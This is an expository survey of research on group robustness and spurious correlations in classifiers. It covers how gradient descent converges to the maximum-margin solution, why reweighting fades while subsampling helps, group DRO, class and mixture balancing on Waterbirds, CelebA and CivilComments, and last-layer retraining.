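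### Where gradient descent ends up on separable data

Training data are linearly separable if some linear classifier labels every example correctly. A linear classifier scores an input x as w·x, and the logistic loss on an example with label y (+1 or −1) is log(1 + exp(−y × w·x)). Once w classifies every example correctly, making it longer always lowers this loss, so gradient descent on separable data lengthens w forever. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of w.

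Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction tends to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the linear separator that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points of both classes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Call y × w·x the margin of an example. Once the margin is large, the example contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−margin).
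2. As w gets longer, all margins grow, and so do the gaps between them. An example with twice the smallest margin contributes a vanishing share of the gradient.
3. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest margin still move w. They are the support vectors, and a w built from them in this way points in the maximum-margin direction.

Example weights have no effect in this limit. A weight of 100 turns exp(−margin) into 100 × exp(−margin), which is about exp(−(margin − 4.6)). The weighted example behaves like one whose margin is 4.6 smaller, and this fixed offset becomes negligible as margins grow without bound. Upsampling doesn't help either, because a hundred copies of a point lie in the same place as the original.

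The distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. The loss falls much faster, as 1/t, so it can be tiny long before the direction settles. Soudry and colleagues also note that the limit depends on the optimizer and is different for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent with adaptive step sizes.

How well reweighting works also depends on the loss function. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the maximum-margin result for linear networks of any depth and a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial. The result fails for losses with heavier tails. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that one such loss, which falls only as a power of the margin, responds better to weights even when the model fits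 all its training data. The weakness of reweighting therefore comes from combining it with logistic or cross-entropy loss, the standard choices for classifiers.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether nonlinear networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each, with weight ratios up to 256 to 1 in either direction. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs that number had no clear relation to the weights. Removing part of one class did change the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of why the effect of the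 weights fades.

### A worked example with one feature

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues used the maximum-margin limit to explain subsampling in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* They compare the maximum-margin classifier for all the data, which stands for ERM, with the one for a subsample. In their simplest case every example is a single number. The majority class has its mean at −μ and the minority class at +μ, with the same symmetric noise around each mean. The best threshold for the worse-off class is then zero. The maximum-margin threshold lies halfway between the two classes' nearest points:

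threshold = ½ × (largest majority value + smallest minority value)

A large sample usually extends further from its mean than a small one, so class imbalance can shift the threshold toward the minority class. Suppose the class means are −4 and +4, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and there are 10,000 majority and 100 minority points. The largest of 10,000 noise values is about 3.85 on average, and the largest of 100 is about 2.51. The majority class therefore extends up to about −0.15 and the minority class down to about 1.49. The threshold falls midway between these points, at about 0.67, which is on the minority side of 0, the midpoint between the class means.

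| Noise | Training data | Largest majority value | Smallest minority value | Threshold | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10,000 and 100 | −0.15 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 0.043% | 0.0002% |
| Gaussian | 100 and 100 | −1.49 | 1.49 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Uniform | 10,000 and 100 | −2.27 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 100 and 100 | −2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

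With all the data, the minority error is about 14 times as high as with the subsample. But if the test data have the same 100-to-1 imbalance, the average error with all the data is only about a fifth as high, because the shifted threshold reduces errors on the class that supplies most of the examples.

These figures use average extremes. In a single subsample, the threshold typically lands about 0.3 above or below zero, where the error of the worse-off class is about 0.01%. Discarding nine tenths of the majority, which leaves 1,000 majority points, removes less than half of the shift, because the largest noise value is still about 3.24 and the threshold is at 0.37.

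Now keep all the points and give each minority point a weight of 100. Let k be the slope of the classifier, the factor by which it multiplies the input. Late in training, the threshold settles where the pulls of the two nearest points cancel, at approximately

threshold = 0.67 − ln(100) / (2k)

At a slope of 10, the weights move the threshold from 0.67 to 0.44, but at a slope of 20 they move it only to 0.55. Reweighting therefore corrects the threshold at first, but the correction shrinks as the slope grows. Because the slope grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, the correction left after t steps halves only after roughly t² steps.

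In the uniform rows of the table, the noise has the same standard deviation of 1, so it falls between −1.73 and 1.73. The most extreme of 100 points is already close to the edge of that range, and even with 10,000 points none can fall outside it, so the imbalance moves the threshold by only 0.017.

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove general versions of both cases with extreme value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in a sample. Let U(n) be the value that a noise term exceeds with probability 1/n. For distributions with Gaussian-like tails, the ERM threshold is off by roughly half of U(p) − U(m), where p and m are the majority and minority sample sizes. In the example, this gives 0.70, close to the 0.67 above. The theorem lets the class means move apart as p grows, because otherwise the training data would stop being separable.

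For bounded distributions, the one-dimensional theorem considers two classes that just touch. It shows that ERM does at least as well as subsampling with at least a fixed probability, about one in sixteen for uniform noise. This rules out a guarantee that subsampling nearly always wins, but it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, so the summary that subsampling "makes no difference" overstates the result.

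The abstract uses the term "heavy tails", which may mislead readers who know it from statistics. In extreme value theory, Gaussian tails are light, and the theorems do not cover truly heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto distribution.

### From unequal classes to unequal groups

Modeling spurious correlations requires a second feature. Chaudhuri and colleagues place four groups in a plane, with the core feature along one axis and the spurious feature along the other. The group means lie at a distance μ from zero on the core axis and ψ on the spurious axis. Each majority group has p points and each minority group has m. The classes are the same size, so the group imbalance tilts the boundary but doesn't change the threshold.

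A boundary that relies partly on the spurious feature moves the majority groups away from it and the minority groups toward it. The majority groups have more points and therefore the furthest outliers, so moving those outliers back can widen the overall margin. The theorem states that if the majority's outliers reach further than the minority's by slightly more than 2ψ, the maximum-margin classifier converges to the one that would be best if the minority groups did not exist. Subsampling the groups to equal size removes the reason to rely on the spurious feature.

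With 10,000 points in each majority group and 100 in each minority group, as in the earlier example, the difference in reach is 1.34, so the condition holds only when ψ is below 0.67. The theorem therefore covers only spurious features that are weak compared with the noise. It fits Waterbirds poorly because the background there is highly informative. A stronger spurious feature still causes a partial tilt. With μ = 4 and ψ = 2, the margin is widest when the majority and minority groups are equally close to the boundary. The minority error is then about 0.10%, compared with 0.003% without the tilt.

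Chaudhuri and colleagues also experimented with real images. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and then trained a new last layer on its 2,048 features, using either all the data or a group-balanced subsample. They repeated this with only the four principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, since the theory applies best in low dimensions. Accuracies are in percent:

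| Dataset | Inputs to the last layer | Worst group, all data | Worst group, subsampled | Average, all data | Average, subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2,048 features | 63 | 88 | 89 | 93 |
| Waterbirds | 4 components | 66 | 89 | 88 | 94 |
| CelebA | 2,048 features | 36 | 83 | 95 | 91 |
| CelebA | 4 components | 40 | 83 | 95 | 90 |

Subsampling raised worst-group accuracy by 23 to 47 points, and reducing the features to four numbers hardly changed the result. Histograms of the components did not look uniform, so the condition on the tails seems to hold, at least loosely.

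These experiments only weakly support the mechanism. They compare subsampling with ERM but not with a reweighted last layer, so they cannot show that discarding data beats reweighting it. With only four numbers per image, a last layer is also unlikely to separate 162,770 photographs perfectly, and the last layers were trained with 100 epochs of Adam, for which the maximum-margin limit does not hold. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude only that the phenomenon "might contribute" to the success of subsampling.

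### Memorization in large models

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation that better suits strong spurious features. An overparameterized model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example, so it can get an example right by exploiting noise peculiar to that example, without using any general pattern. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorization.

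One analysis of memorization uses a linear model with a core feature, a spurious feature and noise features. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Memorizing an example through the noise features makes w longer, so the maximum-margin classifier tends to be the one that memorizes the fewest examples. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature must memorize the minority examples, so its squared length grows with their number. If it relies on the core feature instead, it must memorize every example in which that feature is too noisy, and its squared length grows with the size of the whole dataset.

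In Waterbirds, subsampling can change whether the bird or the background requires less memorization. Suppose the bird is too hard to recognize in 10% of the images (an invented figure), while the background is always clear. On the full training set of 4,795 images, a classifier based on the bird has to memorize about 480 images, while one based on the background has to memorize only the 240 minority images. Group subsampling leaves 224 images, of which the bird classifier has to memorize about 22 and the background classifier 112. Reweighting keeps all 4,795 images, so the classifiers still have to memorize about 480 and 240.

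Sagawa and colleagues proved that, in an extreme case, a maximum-margin classifier with enough noise features gets at most a third of the worst group right, which is worse than guessing. Without noise features, a reweighted classifier gets more than three quarters right on similar data. The proof assumes that at most one example in 2,001 belongs to a minority group, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds, so it shows that the effect can occur but does not predict its size on the benchmarks.

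Their experiments show the effect at ordinary levels of imbalance. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with group upweighting. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy. Networks wide enough to fit all of it fell below 40%, although their average accuracy improved. On Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on random combinations of features from a fixed network. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 combinations, and no model that fit all the training data got above 57.6%.

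With group subsampling the trend reversed, and larger models did better on the worst group. On CelebA, an overparameterized network trained on 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, over ten points above the best upweighted network, with about the same average accuracy. In simulations, large models also no longer did worse than small ones when the groups were the same size or when noise replaced the spurious feature. This is good evidence that the harm comes from the two conditions in the argument, an informative spurious feature and unequal group sizes.

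### Group DRO as a form of reweighting

Group DRO changes its weights during training, which might seem to exempt it from results about fixed weights. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, show how closely it is tied to them. Suppose θ* is a local minimum of the group DRO objective, the number of groups is finite and every group loss is differentiable at θ*. Then there are fixed weights λ_g, at least zero and summing to one, for which

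Σ λ_g × ∇L_g(θ*) = 0

For some choice of group weights, the weighted average loss is flat at θ*. If no such weights existed, some small step would lower every group's loss at once, including the largest, so θ* would not minimize the largest group loss.

For convex losses, a flat point of the weighted average loss is a global minimum, so the right fixed weights can replace group DRO, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues had already shown. For the non-convex losses of deep networks, a flat point may not be a minimum. Słowik and Bottou give an example in which two loss curves cross where both bend downward. The crossing point minimizes the larger of the two losses but is a local maximum of their average, so gradient descent on the average moves away from it. The usual group DRO algorithms also fail to find such a point because they take gradient steps on a weighted average. Słowik and Bottou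 expect this case to be rare in large networks because observed loss surfaces are mostly flat or bend upward along the path of training, but there is no proof of this. They conclude that in practice an efficient group DRO algorithm does not differ substantially from training on a well-chosen mixture.

The converse holds for a modified group DRO objective, which subtracts a constant from each group's loss before taking the maximum. A local minimum of any fixed mixture is also a local minimum of this objective, but the constants must equal the group losses at that minimum. Training on equal-sized groups therefore solves some group DRO problem, though usually one that allows a higher loss in some groups than in others. The group adjustment C/√n_g in the original group DRO experiments works the same way, with constants chosen in advance.

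The right weights λ_g need not be equal, so the equivalence is compatible with group DRO's large lead over group balancing on MultiNLI.

The equivalence becomes uninformative when the network can bring every loss to zero, because all the group gradients are zero at that point and any weights satisfy the equation. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. Its results cover any method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, including methods that change the weights from step to step, such as group DRO.

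The simplest proof by Zhai and colleagues concerns a linear model with squared loss. Every gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the weights. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, exactly one such combination fits all the training data. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO must therefore all converge to the same solution if their training loss goes to zero, though the weights affect the path they take and how fast they converge. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. All three methods converged to the same parameters.

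With logistic loss, training with and without reweighting both lead to the maximum-margin classifier. The proof requires that no example's weight shrinks to zero, and full convergence is guaranteed if the weights converge to positive values. Group DRO's weights did so in the six-image experiment, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee that they will on other data.

Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-loss result to very wide, fully connected networks and show that mild regularization does not make reweighting effective. If a penalty on the size of the parameters leaves the training loss below ε, the outputs differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most about √ε. The weights can matter only if the penalty is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse. The CelebA results in the 2019 group DRO experiments are consistent with this, since group DRO outperformed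 ERM there only with very strong weight decay or early stopping.

Group DRO trained to zero loss should therefore end up close to ERM, and in the same experiments it did on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, its worst-group accuracy remained about 17 points higher than ERM's, which the theory does not predict. This may be because the approach to the limit is slow, so a network can fit all its data while the loss weights still have a large effect. Batch normalization, which rescales activations inside a ResNet-50, may also explain the difference. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, loss weights still affected a residual network after 1,000 epochs, but not when they removed batch normalization.

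This argument does not apply to subsampling, because the smaller dataset has its own maximum-margin classifier. Subsampling can therefore still help when training runs to the end, which is consistent with Idrissi and colleagues' finding that removing regularization reduced its worst-group accuracy only slightly.

### Networks that stop early and data that are not separable

The best models in the main benchmark comparison were far from these limits. On MultiNLI, the best group-upsampling models of Idrissi and colleagues used BERT, which is typically fine-tuned for three or four epochs, and stopped training after two. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT on a smaller collection of sentence pairs, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. The best upsampling models on Waterbirds also stopped early and used strong weight decay.

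In such settings reweighting still works, and the theory gives no reason to expect subsampling to do better. After tuning, group subsampling and group upsampling had almost the same average worst-group accuracy. The theory does explain well why subsampling is less sensitive to the stopping time and to weight decay. But it describes reweighting at the end of training, so it is little help in predicting which method is best at a well-chosen earlier point.

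Zhai and colleagues list early stopping and the restriction to linear or very wide networks as the two main limitations of their work. Even the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds does not meet the linear independence condition, because the training set has 4,795 images and at most 2,048 of their 2,048-dimensional feature vectors can be linearly independent. The maximum-margin result for fixed weights needs only separability, which is easier to satisfy, but experiments suggest that retrained last layers do not reach the maximum-margin solution in practice. All the linear results also assume fixed features, whereas a network changes its features as it trains.

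When the data are not separable, discarding can be the worse choice. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse a linear classifier with squared loss on two Gaussian classes, in the regime where the number of features d is smaller than the number of examples n but of similar size. Let π be the minority's share of the data and δ = d/n. The weight on the minority class that makes the two class errors equal is

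(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

The leading term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the rest is a correction that disappears when examples are plentiful. If the minority class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, the usual weight is 4, but the formula gives 7.

With class means at a distance of 2 from the origin and unit noise, their formulas give an error of 5.5% in both classes for this weight and 9.1% for class subsampling. Subsampling does worse because it leaves only 40% of the examples to estimate the same number of parameters. The gap closes when there are many examples per feature and widens as the minority gets rarer.

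The formula also shows that reweighting becomes less effective as data become scarcer. The required weight grows without limit as δ approaches 2π, and beyond that point no weight makes the class errors equal. When Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network that classified hair texture in CelebA photographs, the best weight on the minority class was also larger with fewer retraining examples. Weighting classes by the inverse of their size may therefore give the minority class too little weight, and a comparison that uses such weights can make subsampling look better than it would against well-tuned ones.

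## Balancing classes when group labels are missing

Class balancing needs no attribute labels, but it also changes the balance of the groups, because each group belongs to a single class. LaBonte and colleagues (2024) examined when this helps or harms the worst group. They also found that on two of the standard datasets, class upsampling and upweighting lose their benefit if training continues long enough.

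### What equal classes do to the groups

Balancing K classes gives each of them 1/K of the training weight and leaves the mix of groups inside each class as it was. The new share of a group g that belongs to class y is

share of g = (1/K) × (examples in g ÷ examples in y)

A group's share therefore rises if its class made up less than 1/K of the data and falls if its class made up more. The table applies the formula to the three datasets with unequal classes. The last column gives the expected number of examples left after class subsampling.

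| Dataset | Group | Share before (%) | Share after class balancing (%) | Examples left after class subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | 73.0 | 47.5 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water | 3.8 | 2.5 | 56 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 2.5 | 56 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on water | 22.0 | 47.5 | 1,057 |
| CelebA | not blond, female | 44.0 | 25.9 | 12,550 |
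| CelebA | not blond, male | 41.1 | 24.1 | 11,717 |
| CelebA | blond, female | 14.1 | 47.1 | 22,880 |
| CelebA | blond, male | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1,387 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, no identity | 55.1 | 31.1 | 18,958 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, identity | 33.6 | 18.9 | 11,557 |
| CivilComments | toxic, no identity | 4.7 | 20.9 | 12,731 |
| CivilComments | toxic, identity | 6.6 | 29.1 | 17,784 |

CelebA is a favorable case for class subsampling, which removes no blond men and raises their share from 0.9% to 2.9%. The larger class loses more than four fifths of its photographs, but its two groups are similar in size and each keeps over 11,000. In CivilComments, class balancing comes close to balancing the groups, with each group's share between 19% and 31%.

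Waterbirds also has a rare group in the larger class, landbirds on water, and class subsampling removes more than two thirds of it. LaBonte and colleagues found that this lowered worst-group accuracy. They attribute the harm to the group's smaller proportion, but class upsampling reduces the group's share to the same 2.5% and does much better on this dataset. The loss of distinct examples is a more likely cause, since the main difference is that upsampling keeps all 184 of the group's images.

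Class balancing also does not weaken the link between class and attribute. Classifying by background alone would still label 95% of the subsampled Waterbirds images correctly. In CelebA, men still make up 48% of non-blond people and 6% of blond people. The normalized mutual information between gender and hair color rises from 0.11 to about 0.20, because the blond class, which has nearly all the gender imbalance, now makes up half of the data. Any benefit to blond men must therefore come from their greater weight in training.

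LaBonte and colleagues list as a limitation that the method cannot help a group with no training examples. On their conference poster, they acknowledge that class balancing improves worst-group accuracy less than more targeted methods do.

### Worst-group accuracy during long training

The main experiments used ConvNeXt-V2 Base for the two image datasets and BERT Base for the text datasets. ConvNeXt-V2 Base is a convolutional network with 88 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet. LaBonte and colleagues wanted to measure the full effect of overfitting, so they trained to completion without early stopping, for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on the other datasets, with about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. The final training loss was roughly 0.0001 on Waterbirds, 0.001 on CelebA and CivilComments, and 0.01 on MultiNLI. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and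 took most settings from earlier work instead of tuning them.

On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under class upsampling and class upweighting collapsed during training and ended no higher than without class balancing. It did not collapse on Waterbirds, where the classes are less imbalanced.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reported falling worst-group accuracy on the same two datasets in 2023 but did not explain it. The decline was surprising because Just Train Twice assumes that a network makes its characteristic errors on rare groups early in training. The 2024 experiments traced the decline to the class upsampling used in the 2023 study.

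Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found the same problem with ResNet-50 and BERT when they balanced groups instead of classes. Group upsampling and group upweighting both lost a large part of their worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments. Group upweighting also collapsed on MultiNLI and declined mildly on Waterbirds. Group subsampling maintained its worst-group accuracy, even on Waterbirds.

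In Hill and colleagues' experiments, worst-group accuracy differed widely between upsampling, upweighting and no balancing, but average test accuracy differed only modestly. A developer who monitored only average accuracy would probably miss the collapse in worst-group accuracy.

### Overfitting as the explanation

LaBonte and colleagues believe that both methods make the network overfit to the rare group within the smaller class by giving each example of that group far more influence. The CelebA training set has only 1,387 blond men, so the network can memorize them without learning what they have in common.

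The class sizes show how unevenly upsampling repeats examples. The figures below assume that one epoch of upsampling draws as many examples as the dataset contains. Without balancing, training would use every example once per epoch.

| Dataset | Ratio of class sizes | Epochs | Draws of each example in the smaller class | Draws of each example in the larger class | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
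| Waterbirds | 3.31 | 100 | 215 | 65 | no |
| CelebA | 5.71 | 20 | 67 | 12 | yes |
| CivilComments | 7.82 | 20 | 88 | 11 | yes |

The collapse occurs where the ratio is highest, which is consistent with the explanation. The absolute number of repetitions is a poor predictor, since training draws each waterbird image over 200 times without a collapse. Three datasets are not enough to determine which quantity matters, because they also differ in many other ways.

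Several other findings support the overfitting explanation. Upsampling and upweighting give similar accuracy curves, even though one repeats examples and the other rescales their loss. Subsampling gives no example extra weight, and it does not collapse on CelebA. Well-timed early stopping also appears to prevent the damage. Idrissi and colleagues had seen some networks reach 100% training accuracy on the worst group while test accuracy stayed well below that, which is direct evidence of memorization. But they found a gap between training and test accuracy for every method, including subsampling, so the gap alone does not show that repeated examples are the cause.

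A second explanation, from the theory of reweighting, is that an upsampled network that fits all its training data drifts back toward the ERM solution. This would explain why balancing does not improve the final accuracy. The two explanations are compatible, because both assume a network that can fit every training example, but only overfitting would explain a final accuracy clearly below ERM's.

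Hill and colleagues attribute the collapse to how the whole network trains on reweighted data, because refitting only the last layer on class-balanced held-out data restored worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The collapsed networks had apparently kept the features needed to recognize blond men.

### Mixing subsampling and upsampling

If subsampling discards too many examples and upsampling repeats too few of them too often, a compromise could reduce both problems. LaBonte and colleagues propose one that they call mixture balancing:

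1. Choose a ratio of class sizes between 1:1 and the original ratio, for example 2:1.
2. Randomly discard examples from the larger class until the classes have this ratio. This happens once, before training.
3. Train on the remaining data with class upsampling, so that each class supplies half of the draws on average.

A 1:1 ratio is equivalent to class subsampling, and the original ratio is equivalent to class upsampling. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 mixture keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and 2,226 of the 3,682 landbirds. About 111 landbirds on water remain, twice as many as after class subsampling. Training draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.31 times under full upsampling.

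The best ratio on Waterbirds was 2:1, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, against 79.9% for upsampling. This lead of 1.2 points is weak evidence with three runs. On CivilComments the best ratio was 3:1, with 77.6%, and the mixture again beat all three standard methods. On CelebA, class subsampling remained best at 74.1%, though the collapse was much milder with the mixture than with upsampling. The ranking of the methods was mostly the same with ResNets and with Swin Transformer, another family of image networks.

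To check whether the discarding step matters, LaBonte and colleagues compared the mixture with a variant that kept the whole dataset and drew the classes in the ratio under test, such as 2:1. The mixture did better than this variant, which also reduces repetition but leaves the classes unequal during training.

Choosing the ratio does not seem to require attribute labels. Selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same choice as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Selecting by the bias-unsupervised validation score, which also works without attribute labels, led to a different choice only on Waterbirds, where it resulted in upsampling and lost the 1.2 points. These comparisons cover only the choice of balancing method and ratio, which is easier than also tuning the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time.

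### Larger networks

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of pretrained ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of pretrained BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million. The effect of model size depended on the balancing method, as it had in the 2020 experiments by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues.

With a suitable form of class balancing, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy. In *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, a master's thesis by one of the researchers on the project, Zhang (2025) reports that with mixture balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% for the largest. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, worst-group accuracy did not improve or fell as networks got larger. Zhang reports declines of more than 10 points in some cases, and the most severe were on CivilComments.

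On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving well after networks were large enough to fit every training example, although the theory of memorization might suggest that gains should stop there. On CivilComments, it fell slightly past that point. LaBonte and colleagues have no full explanation for the difference. The largest gains, up to 40 points, came from networks that did not fit all their training data. BERT never fit all of MultiNLI at any size, and its worst-group accuracy there rose greatly with scale. MultiNLI's classes are equal in size from the start, so this improvement did not come from a balancing method.

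An earlier study of pretrained ResNets without class balancing found that increasing model size either improved worst-group accuracy or left it unchanged. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated the study with class balancing, the benefit of size on Waterbirds became much clearer, both for full fine-tuning and for training only the last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend. How balancing changes the effect of size therefore depends on the network and dataset.

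### Differences that remain between groups

Even with balanced classes, the network represents rare groups less uniformly than common ones. LaBonte and colleagues measured this on the feature vectors that enter the last layer. For each group they computed the covariance matrix of these vectors and its largest eigenvalue λ₁, which is the variance in the direction where the group is most spread out. They then compared the two groups in each class:

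ρ = λ₁ of the smaller group ÷ λ₁ of the larger group

The ratio was at least 1 for every class in every run except one on CelebA. Zhang reports that on CivilComments, λ₁ was more than 1.5 times as large for toxic comments that mention no identity as for toxic comments that mention one.

A wider spread could make it harder for one linear boundary to classify the whole group correctly. In 9 of 12 runs, the class with the highest ρ also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. This held in all three runs on both CelebA and CivilComments, but in only one of three on MultiNLI. This is a correlation over a few runs, and nobody has yet shown that reducing the spread would raise worst-group accuracy.

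### The 2021 advice against class subsampling

Idrissi and colleagues advised against class subsampling because it came last in their comparison, but LaBonte and colleagues found in 2024 that it was the best class-balancing method on CelebA. On Waterbirds, it came last in both studies. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to which class contains the small groups. Their examples and results show that subsampling does harm when the larger class contains a small group, although one sentence in their paper mistakenly says that it helps in this case.

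Tuning explains much of the disagreement on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues evaluated class upsampling at its best tuned performance, whereas LaBonte and colleagues evaluated it at the end of a long run with fixed settings. The type of network is an unlikely cause, because upsampling and upweighting also collapsed on CelebA when LaBonte and colleagues used ResNets.

Early stopping cannot be the only difference, since the best class-upsampling models of 2021 trained on CelebA for almost 19 epochs. They also had much stronger regularization. In each step, weight decay shrinks the parameters by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength, so over T steps it multiplies them by about

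exp(−learning rate × decay strength × T)

if nothing else changes them. The best 2021 setting had a learning rate of 0.0001, a decay strength of 0.01 and batches of two images, or about 1.5 million steps. At a constant learning rate, decay alone would have shrunk the parameters by 78%. In the 2024 runs, with a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay strength of 0.0001 and about 100,000 steps, the figure is at most 0.01%. Those networks had practically no weight decay to limit memorization.

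Class subsampling thus had the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA in 2024 largely because the accuracy of the other methods had collapsed. Its 74.1% is lower than the 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues obtained from tuned ERM with no balancing, although the networks differ. A developer who has attribute labels for a validation set would probably gain more from tuning and early stopping than from switching to class subsampling. Without such labels, subsampling or a mixture is the safer choice for long training, provided that the rare groups are in the smaller class. Because the developer may not know whether they are, there is reason to compare several ratios by worst-class accuracy.

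Class subsampling makes the four coarse groups in CivilComments nearly equal, yet it scored ten points below ERM in 2021, so group structure does not explain that result. Subsampling also discards 87% of the non-toxic comments, and this loss of data may outweigh the better balance. The 3:1 mixture that did best in 2024 keeps three times as many non-toxic comments.

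## Retraining only the last layer on group-balanced data

The methods so far change the data or the loss for the whole network. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the network with ordinary ERM, then replaces only the last layer with one fitted on held-out data with groups of equal size. It scored about as well as group DRO on three of the four standard datasets and three points lower on MultiNLI. This suggests that a network with poor worst-group accuracy has often learned the core feature but gives it too little weight.

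### Earlier work on retraining the classifier

A network's feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer adds these up using separate weights for each class. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied the two parts separately in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They used long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many examples and many have few. One of their datasets, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each.

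"Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition" trained a network on the natural mix of classes, froze its feature extractor, and trained a new last layer for ten epochs with class upsampling. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 44.4% to 49.5%. It rose from 7.7% to 27.0% for classes with fewer than 20 training images, but fell from 65.9% to 61.5% for those with more than 100. Retraining the whole network in the second stage reached only 46.3%, or 48.8% with a lower learning rate. Features learned from the natural mix also worked better than those learned with class-balanced sampling.

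Part of the problem was that larger classes had longer weight vectors and therefore tended to get higher scores. Dividing each vector by a power of its length, with no retraining, gave 49.4%. This helps when class sizes are unequal, but it could not remove a spurious correlation, because it doesn't change the relative weights of bird and background within each class. The retraining method is still a baseline for long-tailed data. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) combines it with a first-stage loss that accounts for class sizes.

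Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, applied the idea to rare groups. They froze an ERM network and retrained its last layer on group-subsampled data. As an alternative, they kept the old layer and chose a different decision threshold for each attribute value, which requires knowing the attribute at test time. They found that both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training itself, and that with them larger networks could do better on the worst group. However, they retrained the layer on data the network had already seen, which later turned out to reduce accuracy substantially.

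At about the same time as DFR, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion for domain generalization, where the test data come from a source absent from training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM, froze it and fitted a linear classifier on data that included examples from the test source. They call this "cheating" because a real developer would not have such examples. The resulting classifier beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 points and usually came close to a whole network trained on all sources. The same linear fit did not reliably work on features from pretraining alone, so ERM fine-tuning must have contributed much of the useful information.

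### Evidence that ERM learns core features

To find out what an ERM network learns about birds, Kirichenko and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They tested each network on the original test images and on copies with a plain grey background. On the grey images the groups differ only by class, so the worst group is simply the worse class. Worst-group accuracy, in percent:

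| Training images | Original test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches the bird in 95% (standard) | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row had no minority examples in its training data. It misclassifies most of its worst group on the original images, but with the backgrounds removed it does almost as well as a network trained only on birds. It can therefore recognize the birds, but the background overrides them when the two conflict. The same happened when a network was trained to classify backgrounds that were perfectly correlated with the birds. It scored 36.1% on the original images and 92.7% with the birds removed.

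The network in the last row, trained on grey backgrounds, could not have learned the spurious correlation, yet it scored only 75.2% on the original images, about the same as standard ERM. Unfamiliar backgrounds evidently lower accuracy too, so a low score in the middle column does not measure only reliance on the background.

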